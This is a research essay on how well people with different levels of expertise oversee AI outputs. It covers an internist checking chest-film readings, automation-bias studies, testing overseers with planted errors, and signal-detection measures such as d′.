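This research measured how expert people felt rather than their actual expertise. The same three researchers later proposed that people who know more about a topic are less likely to claim false knowledge of it, according to a journal notice from OBHDP (2024), *New article in OBHDP (September 11th, 2024)*. An article from the Templeton Foundation describes a study by Han and Dunning that is consistent with this. They quizzed experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and the experts were less overconfident on average.

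Real expertise seems to improve people's sense of their limits within their field, while merely feeling expert seems to make it worse. An adjacent expert may be affected in both ways. The internist is justifiably confident in internal medicine, but she may also feel expert about chest films because she has always thought of them as part of internal medicine. Atir and colleagues found that people overclaimed knowledge specifically in the fields where they rated themselves highly, so the danger probably depends on where she draws the boundary of her own field. Similarly, a software engineer who sees statistics as a separate subject may be a safer overseer than one who sees it as a branch of programming.

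In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock compared experts' forecasts inside and outside their specialty. Over some twenty years, he collected forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They were about as accurate outside their specialty as within it. Undergraduates who had read a short briefing did worse. General knowledge helped, but accuracy levelled off with further specialisation.

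That result may not carry over to chest films. Political events offer few reliable cues and slow feedback, which makes skill hard to acquire, so even the specialists had little expertise in the task. Pope, in *Devin G. Pope Says Expert Advice Isn't Always Better*, reports something similar about professors who forecast the results of an experiment on what motivates people to work hard. By several measures, they did no better than students and other non-experts. When hardly anyone can do a task well, coming from a neighbouring field is hardly a disadvantage. Radiologists can read chest films well, so an internist can fall short of them.

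### Transitive expert error

*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) describes three steps by which confidence might carry over from one field to another. The software engineer checking the clinic's no-show model can illustrate them.

1. Shared vocabulary makes the problem look familiar. The AI agent reports that the model passed validation and did very well on the test data. Engineers use both words every day. To them a test checks that a program does what it should, and validation often means checking that an input has the right format. In statistics, test data are records held back from training, and a good score on them does not rule out leakage.
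2. Familiarity produces confidence. The report makes sense to the engineer, who has years of good experience with reports that make sense. Mars argues that a false match between a problem and one's experience feels exactly like a true one.
3. Confidence removes the reason to check. People usually stop to think when something seems odd or difficult. Nothing does here, so the engineer never asks when the clinic's staff filled in the field on which the model relies.

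Mars adds that thinking harder may not help, because the engineer will still use the tools of software engineering and may only find better reasons for the wrong conclusion. IG's technologists, who shortened marketing articles as if they were manuals, may have done something similar. According to Mars, the error is most likely when the two fields share vocabulary, people expect an immediate answer, and feedback comes late or never. An internist on a night shift could easily face all three conditions.

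The account predicts that where two fields look alike but work differently, experts from one should do worse in the other than people who know neither. Mars calls this transitive expert error and distinguishes it from ordinary overconfidence because it requires real expertise. The abstract states as a fact that such experts "reliably underperform novices", but the paper is theoretical and reports no new data. The prediction therefore depends on the older research the paper cites, which gives it little support.

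Mars uses Tetlock's forecasters as a main example, stressing that they barely beat chance and that the famous ones did worse than the obscure ones. Both findings reflect badly on experts, but fame is not the same as distance from one's field. In the relevant comparison, the experts outside their field did better than the undergraduates. Mars also cites research in which surgeons and internists, given identical cases, each leaned towards their own specialty's kind of treatment. This shows that training shapes judgement, but the research compared specialists with each other, not with novices.

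Mars relies repeatedly on a 1999 paper by Pamela Hinds for the claim that experts feel no uncertainty when they move outside their field. Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would need for a task, and the experts underestimated the time. Their expertise did cause this error, but they were misjudging beginners at a task they knew well, not working outside their field. Mars also cites Laura Novick's 1988 experiments on mathematical problems, which are if anything unhelpful to the theory, because the more skilled students were better at seeing the structure beneath a problem's surface.

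The longest example is the 2008 financial crisis. Physicists and mathematicians had built models of financial risk with methods from physics, but traders, unlike particles, change their behaviour in response to published theories about them. Mars remarks that novices without physics training would not have built these models. That is true, but novices were not attempting the same job, so we don't know whether they would have managed the risk better.

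Cases like that of the adult-ward nurse in the neonatal unit may offer better support, but they concern particular judgements. They don't show that an adjacent expert does worse than a novice across a whole task, where the rest of her knowledge also counts. A fair test would give both groups the same outputs, with planted errors that look correct by the standards of the expert's own field, because if adjacent experts do worse than novices anywhere, it is probably on those errors.

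### The objection from statistics

Much of the research on misplaced confidence builds on a 1999 paper by Kruger and Dunning, who reported that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. In the best-known figures, people who scored around the 12th percentile put themselves at the 62nd (discussed in a sceptical BMJ column by Aronson, 2022). The usual explanation is that judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. A review of physicians' self-assessment, *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, gives the example of algebra students, who need to understand factoring to check whether they have factored an equation correctly.

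Critics reply that much of the pattern would appear even if weak and strong performers knew themselves equally well. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th, will overestimate themselves by about 53 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 88th, will underestimate themselves by about 23. Luck adds to the effect through regression to the mean. Some people land in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, and a self-rating based on years of experience will look inflated next to that one score. The mathematician Eric Gaze (2023) concludes that Kruger and Dunning showed only that most people think they are better than average. He also concludes that very few people are unskilled and unaware of it.

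The objection applies strongly to studies that use the same test score both to sort people and to measure how far they misjudged themselves. It applies partly to Lackner and colleagues, who took both measures from the same quiz, but regression alone would normally produce a gap that shrinks steadily as knowledge rises, and theirs peaks in the middle. It applies much less to Hong and colleagues, who sorted people at random, or to Sanchez and Dunning, who followed beginners as they learned. The objection therefore weakens the evidence for the beginner's bubble less than the evidence for the original Dunning-Kruger effect.

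The dispute matters less to a hospital than to psychologists. An internist at the 12th percentile who believes she is at the 62nd will sign off bad readings, whether or not radiologists are equally poor at rating themselves. But if the critics are right, the hospital should be wary of the radiologists' self-ratings as well as the internists'.

### Some knowledge of AI

Employers often treat familiarity with AI as a qualification for overseeing it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how this familiarity affects people's readiness to follow AI advice. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked them to decide from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had five practice rounds, then ten real ones with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after answering, they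 received a randomly correct or incorrect recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn combined two quiz questions about AI, exposure to the subject through news and friends, and experience with coding and AI applications into one index. People at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% as AI background increased, then fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and the most knowledgeable find a balance.

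The main result doesn't quite show that, because it counts every change of answer, good or bad. It mostly measures how readily people accept advice, not how well they tell good advice from bad. A separate analysis is more informative on this point. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the accuracy of changes made on the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased, so knowing about AI may have helped weak performers judge the advice. However, there is little data at the top of the scale, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

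Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages include trials where the AI was right. The researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%. Both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials, so the cadets were not simply more stubborn.

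The cadets scored much higher on AI background, but this score did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for which group a person was in. The cadets also had military training, did better in the practice rounds (77% correct versus 52%) and took part three years later. Any of these could explain the difference, so the results do not show that a course on AI halves automation bias.

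A study from Aalto University in Finland gives a reason to distrust AI literacy as a credential. Participants answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help and estimated their scores, with extra pay for accurate estimates. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that people in the two experiments, which had 246 and 452 participants, scored about three points higher with AI but overestimated their scores by about four. According to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Helsinki research institute HIIT, the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern vanished because everyone overestimated, and people who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated more. Most participants pasted in the question and took the first answer.

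The phrase "considered themselves" means that people rated their own knowledge of AI. People who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their logic, and this alone could link the two ratings. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against asking people how much they know about AI than against teaching them about it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) supports this reading. Students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they handled a language model during a science task nor how well they did, but a workshop improved how they used it.

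Misplaced confidence can also make people rely on AI too little. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that people who overestimate their own performance tend to trust themselves over an AI that performs better than they do. The effect may depend on what a person is overconfident about. An internist who is too sure of her own reading may reject a correct AI reading, while one who is too sure that she would spot a faulty AI reading is more likely to accept one.

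### What happens when an AI supplies an answer

Most of the older research tested people who worked without advice. An overseer has a finished answer in front of her, and seeing one changes how willing people are to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 members of the public. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that a language model was likely to get wrong. The first experiment used a live model, and the other four used only recorded answers that the researchers knew to be false.

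| Experiment | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| Recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| Confidence ratings added | 17% | 1% |
| Same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| No confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| Same, with a reminder of the stakes at every question | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% |
| Same, with a reminder of the stakes at every question | 39% | 7% |

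Without money at stake, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people working alone. They must have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right. Yet their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people working alone. With money at stake, average confidence was 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without it.

Participants won ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, so answering made sense only if they were at least 50% sure. With these incentives, people asked for AI advice less often and were right more often when they had it, but they still rarely declined to answer. In the experiment with reminders and optional advice, participants with AI were right 16% of the time and declined 8% of the time, losing an average of about six cents a question. Those without AI lost about half a cent. AI and incentives affected "don't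 know" answers largely independently, although Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect of incentives.

The advice in this study was almost always wrong, so the results don't show how people respond to AI that is usually right. Such AI might make people even less cautious, but accepting its answers would then often be sensible. The participants were also ordinary film viewers, and we don't know whether a professional with a reputation to protect would give way as easily. Physicians in the chest X-ray experiment were somewhat less confident when they were wrong, which is some reason not to assume that she would.

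The results weaken the case for a dip. Mars expects novices to do better than adjacent experts because novices approach unfamiliar problems cautiously. The film viewers were cautious when they worked alone, but they lost nearly all of that caution once an AI offered an answer. If novices lose their caution this easily, adjacent experts would have to be very overconfident to do worse than them.

### Questions to ask before the work starts

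The sharp drop in "don't know" answers suggests asking an overseer about her limits before she sees any AI output. The following questions suit an internist who is about to check chest films. A radiologist should help prepare the questions and judge the answers.

1. Which of these judgements would you make yourself, and which would you pass on? She should answer for each judgement separately, because a general question invites a general feeling of competence. The hospital can keep her answers and see later whether she still refers those cases once an AI has offered a reading.
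2. If ten readings contained a mistake of this kind, how many would you catch? A number is useful because the hospital can compare it with the result of a test. "I'm fairly comfortable with chest films" is not.
3. What does this word mean here? The radiologist should choose words that both fields use but understand differently. For the engineer, "validation" and "test" would be good choices. A fluent definition from the wrong field is a clearer warning than a hesitant one.
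4. Which of these terms do you know well? The list should include a few invented ones, and she can be told so, since a warning did not stop people in the 2015 study from overclaiming. One false claim may be a slip. Several suggest that she cannot feel where her knowledge stops.
5. What could be wrong with a reading that looks fine to you, and where would you look for it? An internist who mentions the top of the lung and the area behind the heart knows at least where the blind spots are. If she has no answer, her confidence in a clean-looking film is worth little.
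6. How did you learn this, and how recently? A short course last month is a reason to test her sooner, because confidence tends to run ahead of skill at that stage.
7. What would make you call the radiologist tonight, and what happens when you do? If the honest answer is that the radiologist gets annoyed, the hospital has found a problem that no amount of self-knowledge will solve.

The list leaves out "How much do you know about AI?" because the answer predicts too little. It is reasonable to ask whether the overseer knows how this particular system tends to fail, but she should have to give examples.

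No study has tested these questions as a set, and an overseer can answer all of them well and still miss errors. They are most useful for revealing what an overseer doubts she can judge. If the internist says she cannot judge escaped air, the hospital can believe her and send those films to the radiologist from the first night. But the hospital has no evidence beyond her word that she can judge it until she has found some.

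## Testing an overseer with planted errors

The hospital has to test the internist with planted errors to find out whether she can catch escaped air. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such tests with checklists. A checklist can confirm that somebody has warned the internist about automation bias and that the system has a stop button, but not whether she can find an error. A test gives evidence of whether she can, but it takes far more work, needs people who know how to run experiments, and may have to be repeated when the system or the staff changes.

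### Building the test

The test should use real outputs from the system the internist will oversee, such as AI readings of films from last year's archive. Two radiologists can judge each reading separately and settle their disagreements with later scans or the patient's eventual diagnosis. They have to check the readings that seem right as carefully as the wrong ones. Otherwise the internist may lose marks for spotting an error that the radiologists missed. The radiologists should not take the test themselves.

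If the archive contains too few errors, the radiologists can plant more by altering correct readings, but they should first find out what usually goes wrong. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes that found six omissions and one confabulation, a record of procedures that nobody had performed. A test made up mostly of invented procedures would therefore poorly represent that system's errors.

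Omissions also seem to be harder to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. Together, the systems caught 93 errors, and the seven they all missed were deleted passages. The reviewers in this test were AI systems, but a person also has to know what belongs in a text to notice that it is missing, and an expert from a neighbouring field often won't know.

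If the system displays a confidence score, the planted errors need realistic scores too. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The rate at which people adopted wrong advice was 28% when the AI's stated confidence averaged 70%, and 41% when it averaged 80%.

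The share of planted errors should be realistic because people miss more errors when they are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of medical images and airport baggage. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not clearly change. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. The largest shifts came from small studies, so the average shift is probably somewhat inflated, but its direction was very consistent.

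A test in which half the readings are wrong would therefore make the internist look more vigilant than she is on an ordinary night. But if the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, a test that matches that rate needs 1,000 readings to include 20 errors. A share of 10% or 20% is a reasonable compromise, as long as the hospital remembers that she will probably catch fewer errors in practice. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right. An internist rarely finds out so quickly on a night shift, so the hospital should hold back the results until the end of the test.

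The internist should accept or reject each reading, mark any fault she sees, and state how sure she is of her decision, from 50% to 100%. Marking the fault matters because she might reject a reading over a harmless shadow and never notice the escaped air. The hospital needs her final decision as well as her doubts. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They often disagreed with planted errors but rarely changed their own ratings as a result.

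### Why the test needs three groups

Suppose the internist rejects eight of 20 wrong readings. That number alone reveals little about her ability. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that catching an error depends on how detectable it is as well as on the overseer's ability. Giving radiologists the same test shows how many of these errors a trained person would catch. If they catch nine, the internist is about as good an overseer as the hospital can get. If they catch 19, she is missing many errors that a radiologist would catch.

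Testing novices, such as the hospital's administrators, shows how many errors people can catch without medical knowledge. For example, anyone could notice an AI reading that mentions the left lung in one sentence and the right lung in the next. If the administrators also catch eight errors, knowing internal medicine is apparently not helping the internist with this task. If they catch 12 without rejecting more correct readings, that knowledge may be making the internist worse at it. The 2021 chest X-ray experiment, a real test with planted errors, included no novices.

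All three groups need the same readings, in random order and with the time an overseer would have on a normal shift. Otherwise, one group might do better only because it got easier errors or had more time.

### The measures

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects. The false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that she rejects. Over-reliance lowers the hit rate and under-reliance raises the false alarm rate, so a test has to measure both. Litvak did not count false alarms, so we can't tell whether the system that caught 71 of the 100 errors was better at telling wrong outputs from right ones than the system that caught 30, or just flagged more outputs overall.

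Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which separates discrimination from general readiness to accept. The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two kinds overlap, since some right outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The overseer rejects an output when her suspicion passes a certain threshold. Her discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong and right outputs arouse, in standard deviations:

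d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the overseer cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. The formula assumes that the overseer's suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs.

The acceptance threshold, written c, is the amount of suspicion it takes for her to reject an output:

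c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

c is positive when she leans towards accepting outputs and negative when she leans towards rejecting them. Some researchers define a hit the other way round. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, count a hit when a person follows correct AI advice, which leaves d′ the same but reverses the sign of c. Across ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, they found that people could not tell correct advice from incorrect advice well enough.

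Neither formula works if an overseer catches every error or none, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of wrong outputs, and doing the same for false alarms and right outputs. Caruso and colleagues instead replace a rate of 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of wrong outputs for the hit rate and the number of right outputs for the false-alarm rate. If an overseer catches 20 errors out of 20, both methods give a hit rate of about 97.5%.

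Two further measures use the confidence ratings. The first is mean confidence minus accuracy, which shows whether someone is overconfident overall. If the internist is 92% sure on average but right 80% of the time, the result is +12 percentage points. Someone who is too unsure about easy films and too sure about hard ones may still score zero, so the hospital should also calculate the internist's average confidence on missed errors, the wrong outputs she accepted. If she is very sure of these, she won't ask anyone else to look at them.

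### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A radiologist, an internist and an administrator each check the same 100 AI readings, of which 20 are wrong.

| Measure | Task expert | Adjacent expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 20 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 80 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hit rate | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
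| d′ | 1.81 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 80% | 76% |
| Mean confidence | 88% | 92% | 66% |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | +2 | +12 | −10 |
| Mean confidence on missed errors | 75% | 90% | 58% |

For the internist, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03. Her accuracy is 80% because she rejects eight wrong readings and accepts 72 correct ones.

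Someone who accepted every reading without looking at it would also score 80%. By accuracy alone, the internist looks no better than that person, although she catches eight errors, and the administrator looks worse. When most outputs are right, accuracy depends mainly on how often an overseer accepts them, so d′ is a better measure of how well the overseer can tell right outputs from wrong ones.

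In a real test, reported in *EduPanel*, experts got results close to the internist's. They caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Evidently, experts in a subject can still miss more than half the errors planted in AI output.

A high d′ is not enough to make someone the right choice. Suppose a second radiologist is more suspicious and rejects 19 of the 20 wrong readings but also 35 of the 80 right ones. Her d′ is 1.80, almost the same as the first radiologist's, but her accuracy is only 64%. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best threshold depends on how common the problem is and on the harm or benefit of each outcome. The second radiologist misses five fewer errors than the first but rejects 27 more right readings, so her threshold is better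 if a missed error does more than about five times as much harm as a needless rejection. That may well be true of escaped air in the chest.

### Adding referral

Now suppose the hospital refers a reading to a radiologist whenever the overseer accepts it with less than 70% confidence.

| Outcome | Adjacent expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 12 | 16 |
| Of these, referred | 2 | 15 |
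| Right outputs referred | 5 | 50 |
| Total referrals | 7 | 65 |
| Errors that slip past | 10 | 1 |

If the radiologist judges every referred reading correctly, the administrator lets one error through and the internist lets through ten. The administrator's discrimination is less than half as good as the internist's, but she is unsure about nearly all the errors she misses, while the internist is confident about most of hers. Poor calibration can therefore outweigh better discrimination. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives a similar result for AI advisers, showing that people can make better decisions with a less accurate AI than with a more accurate one if the less accurate AI's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

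The administrator's advantage depends entirely on referral. If no radiologist is available, she lets 16 errors through and the internist lets through 12. Referrals also take up radiologists' time. The administrator makes 58 more referrals than the internist and lets nine fewer errors through, so preventing each of those errors takes between six and seven extra referrals. If a radiologist spends ten minutes on each film, that is about an hour per error. A hospital might gladly spend that hour to avoid missing a collapsed lung but not to correct a typing mistake.

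Much of the administrator's success comes from referring so many readings. If the hospital picked 65 of her 88 acceptances at random, it would catch about 12 of the 16 errors, so her sense of which readings were doubtful accounts for only about three of the 15 errors she refers. The hospital may therefore be able to catch more of the internist's errors by raising her cut-off and referring all but her most confident acceptances. If her confidence separates good acceptances from bad ones as well at the new cut-off as it did at 70%, and the bell-curve assumption holds, 65 referrals from her would leave only one or two errors, making her about as safe as the administrator. The hospital can set a personal cut-off only if it has recorded her confidence for every decision, and the cut-off won't work if she is 100% sure of nearly everything.

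The radiologist in this example catches only 70% of errors, so it is also generous to assume that she is always right. If she catches the same share of the referred errors, five or six errors get through when the administrator is the overseer and ten or eleven when the internist is. The administrator still does better, but by about five errors instead of nine.

### How such tests mislead

Twenty errors are too few to measure one person's hit rate precisely. These are the 95% intervals for the example, the ranges of true hit rates that fit the results reasonably well.

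| Overseer | Errors caught, of 20 | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task expert | 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| Adjacent expert | 8 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| Novice | 4 | 20% | 8% to 42% |

The internist's interval overlaps both of the others. If she and the administrator both had a true hit rate of 30%, their scores would still differ by four or more errors in over a fifth of such tests. With 100 planted errors, a hit rate of 40% would have an interval of 31% to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 40% and 20%, the hospital would need about 80 errors, or 400 readings if a fifth of them are wrong.

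Testing more people helps, but not in proportion to the number of decisions they make. If ten internists check the same 20 errors, they make 200 decisions, but the hospital still learns about only 20 errors, which may be unusually easy or hard. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a benchmark of about 180 planted errors in each of two fields. It calculates uncertainty by resampling whole scientific papers, not single errors, because errors in the same paper may be easy or hard for the same reasons.

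If the planted errors are too obvious, everyone will score well. In the same benchmark, most AI reviewers caught more errors as the errors became more obvious, and people would probably do the same. The radiologists who prepare the test should grade each error for difficulty in advance, and the hospital should report a separate detection rate for each grade. An internist who catches all the blatant errors and none of the subtle ones might have the same overall score as one who catches half of each, but the two need different help.

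Averaging results over all cases can also hide serious failures. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rate how worried they were about patients in ten intensive-care cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. Morey and colleagues recommend separately examining the cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly.

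People look harder when they know they are being tested. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people found more targets when a camera was filming them. An internist who knows the readings contain planted errors may also lower her threshold for rejecting them. The hospital can check for this by comparing how often she rejects readings in the test and on her normal shifts. In the worked example, she rejects 10% of correct readings and catches 40% of errors. If she rejects only 2% of correct readings on a normal night and her d′ is still 1.03, she will catch about 15% of errors.

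One solution is to plant errors in ordinary work without telling the overseer when. Airports do this with software that inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage. Screeners who spot a fake threat learn immediately that it was a test, and in the United States those who fall below a monthly standard have to retrain. A hospital that planted false readings would have to withdraw each one before anyone used it to treat a patient.

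Planting errors regularly also changes the performance it is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. After the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and gave feedback on them, the students found more Ts in the other displays. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was greatest for the kind that appeared most often in the extra displays. Regular tests with escaped air might therefore make the internist better at finding escaped air without helping her find a tumour. Her score on planted errors would then exaggerate how well she catches other kinds.

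Grouping people by self-rated expertise can blur the comparison. In the data-science study by Ma and colleagues, self-rated expertise poorly predicted who would find the flaw. Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. It is better to measure skill directly, by having everyone judge some films without AI before the main test.

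*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 58 volunteers from a citizen-science project, who watched videos of mouse brains and decided whether blood was flowing through a vessel or had stalled. All of them had done the task before, so a questionnaire might have classed them all as experienced. Yet when they judged 40 videos without AI, they fell into three groups with average scores of 51%, 68% and 88%. Half the vessels had stalled, so the lowest group scored about what they would have by guessing.

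The volunteers then judged other videos with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Of the 16 people in the lowest group, 15 improved, while the highest group stayed at 88% on average. Of the 33 in the middle group, 20 improved and 11 got worse. Some of these changes are probably luck, since 40 videos give only a rough measure of skill. Still, an average for all 58 would have hidden how differently the AI affected the three groups.

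Task experts also vary a great deal in how many errors they catch. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper. On average they found about three of the nine errors, but for one paper the standard deviation was 1.9, so some reviewers found almost none and others found half or more. Luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4 at most, so the reviewers must also have differed in skill or effort. A hospital could well have an internist who catches more errors than its weakest radiologist.

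The hospital will appoint particular people, so it needs individual scores as well as group averages. If it tests ten internists and picks the one with the highest score, that person probably had some luck as well as skill. A second test with new errors would give a more accurate estimate of how many she will catch.

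## Comparing people of different expertise on the same AI advice

Before building its own test, a hospital can look at experiments in which people with different expertise judged the same AI advice. The most useful ones include some wrong advice and compare groups that differ in how well they do the task.

### Radiologists and other physicians reading chest X-rays

The 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues meets both conditions. Each physician saw a chest X-ray, a short patient history and a written diagnosis. They could accept the diagnosis, accept it with a small change, or reject it and suggest another. Human experts wrote all the diagnoses, but the experiment attributed them to an AI model called CHEST-AI for some physicians and to Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist, for others.

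The label had little effect on what people did. Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. The internists and emergency physicians rated the two sources similarly. The accuracy of the advice mattered more. Wrong advice lowered the radiologists' ratings by 1.00 points and the other physicians' by 0.40, so the other physicians did notice a difference in quality, but much less strongly.

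Both groups did better with right advice than with wrong advice, by 40 percentage points for the radiologists and 38 for the others. The same margin can separate two high scores or two low ones, so these figures alone don't show whether radiologists are as easy to mislead as internists. Each physician received two wrong diagnoses, so the shares of physicians who accepted both and who rejected both give the overall share of wrong diagnoses each group rejected. Adding the margin gives the group's score on right advice. The last three rows of this table come from that calculation.

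| Measure | Radiologists | Internists and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong diagnoses rejected (hit rate) | about 50% | about 38% |
| Right diagnoses rejected (false alarm rate) | about 10% | about 25% |
| d′ | about 1.3 | about 0.4 |

The internists and emergency physicians were much worse than the radiologists at telling good advice from bad. They accepted more of the wrong diagnoses and rejected more of the right ones. Gaube and colleagues describe a general tendency to agree with advice, strongest among the physicians with less expertise, but in these figures those physicians agreed more only when the advice was wrong. Over all eight cases, the internists and emergency physicians accepted about 72% of the diagnoses and the radiologists about 80%, so the less expert group was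 no more trusting overall.

The experiment gave physicians credit for rejecting a wrong diagnosis even if their alternative was also wrong. That would be a flaw in a test of diagnosis, but it makes the results more useful for studying oversight, because an overseer who stops a wrong diagnosis has done her job even if she cannot supply the right one.

Nobody read the films without advice, so it is unclear how many of the accepted errors the advice caused. One film showed escaped air at the top of a lung, which an internist might have missed even without the advice. The physicians also took part online, in 10 to 15 minutes, for a chance to win a prize, and they might take more care with a real patient.

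The researchers analysed the two groups separately, as planned, and did not test the difference between them. Calculated from the counts, the gap in the share who accepted both wrong diagnoses is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 26, so its direction is fairly certain but its size is not. Individual scores also varied widely. About 28% of the 127 internists and emergency physicians scored half marks or less, compared with 3% of the radiologists, but five of the 127 got all eight cases right.

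Both groups were less confident in their wrong diagnoses, and this pattern was at least as clear among the internists and emergency physicians as among the radiologists. That is evidence against explaining the errors simply as misplaced confidence. Together with the 0.40-point drop in the internists' and emergency physicians' quality ratings, it suggests that many of them had a faint suspicion about the advice and accepted it anyway. The experiment did not give them the option of calling a radiologist, so it cannot show whether the suspicion was strong enough to make anyone do so.

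In their 2023 study, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians from the same specialties only correct advice. Marking the finding on the image raised the accuracy of the internists and emergency physicians by 5.7 points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could easily be chance. Every mistake was a rejection of good advice, so the study can measure under-reliance but not over-reliance. Physicians who accepted a marked finding may have understood it or simply found the mark convincing. To distinguish these explanations, a study would need to put some marks in the wrong place.

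The radiologists in that study, who were the task experts, were more confident than the other physicians by 0.72 points on a seven-point scale, and they were also more often right. Radiologists who thought the advice came from an AI were 0.32 points more confident than those who thought a colleague had written it. Labelling the advice as AI made almost no difference to the other physicians' confidence.

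### Dermatologists and primary care physicians

Primary care physicians see many rashes but aren't dermatologists, so they are adjacent experts when they check an AI's diagnosis of a skin disease. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries for *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. Participants looked at a photograph and typed up to three possible diagnoses. They then saw an AI's suggestion and could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or ignore it. After each case they learned the right answer.

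The researchers used two versions of the AI. The real one was right 47% of the time. To imitate a future system, they created the other by replacing about two thirds of the real one's mistakes with correct answers, which raised accuracy to 84%. Systems have improved a great deal since, so the gains from the weaker version are now mainly of historical interest.

| Leading diagnosis correct, eight main diseases | Without AI | With the weaker AI |
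|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27% | 36% |
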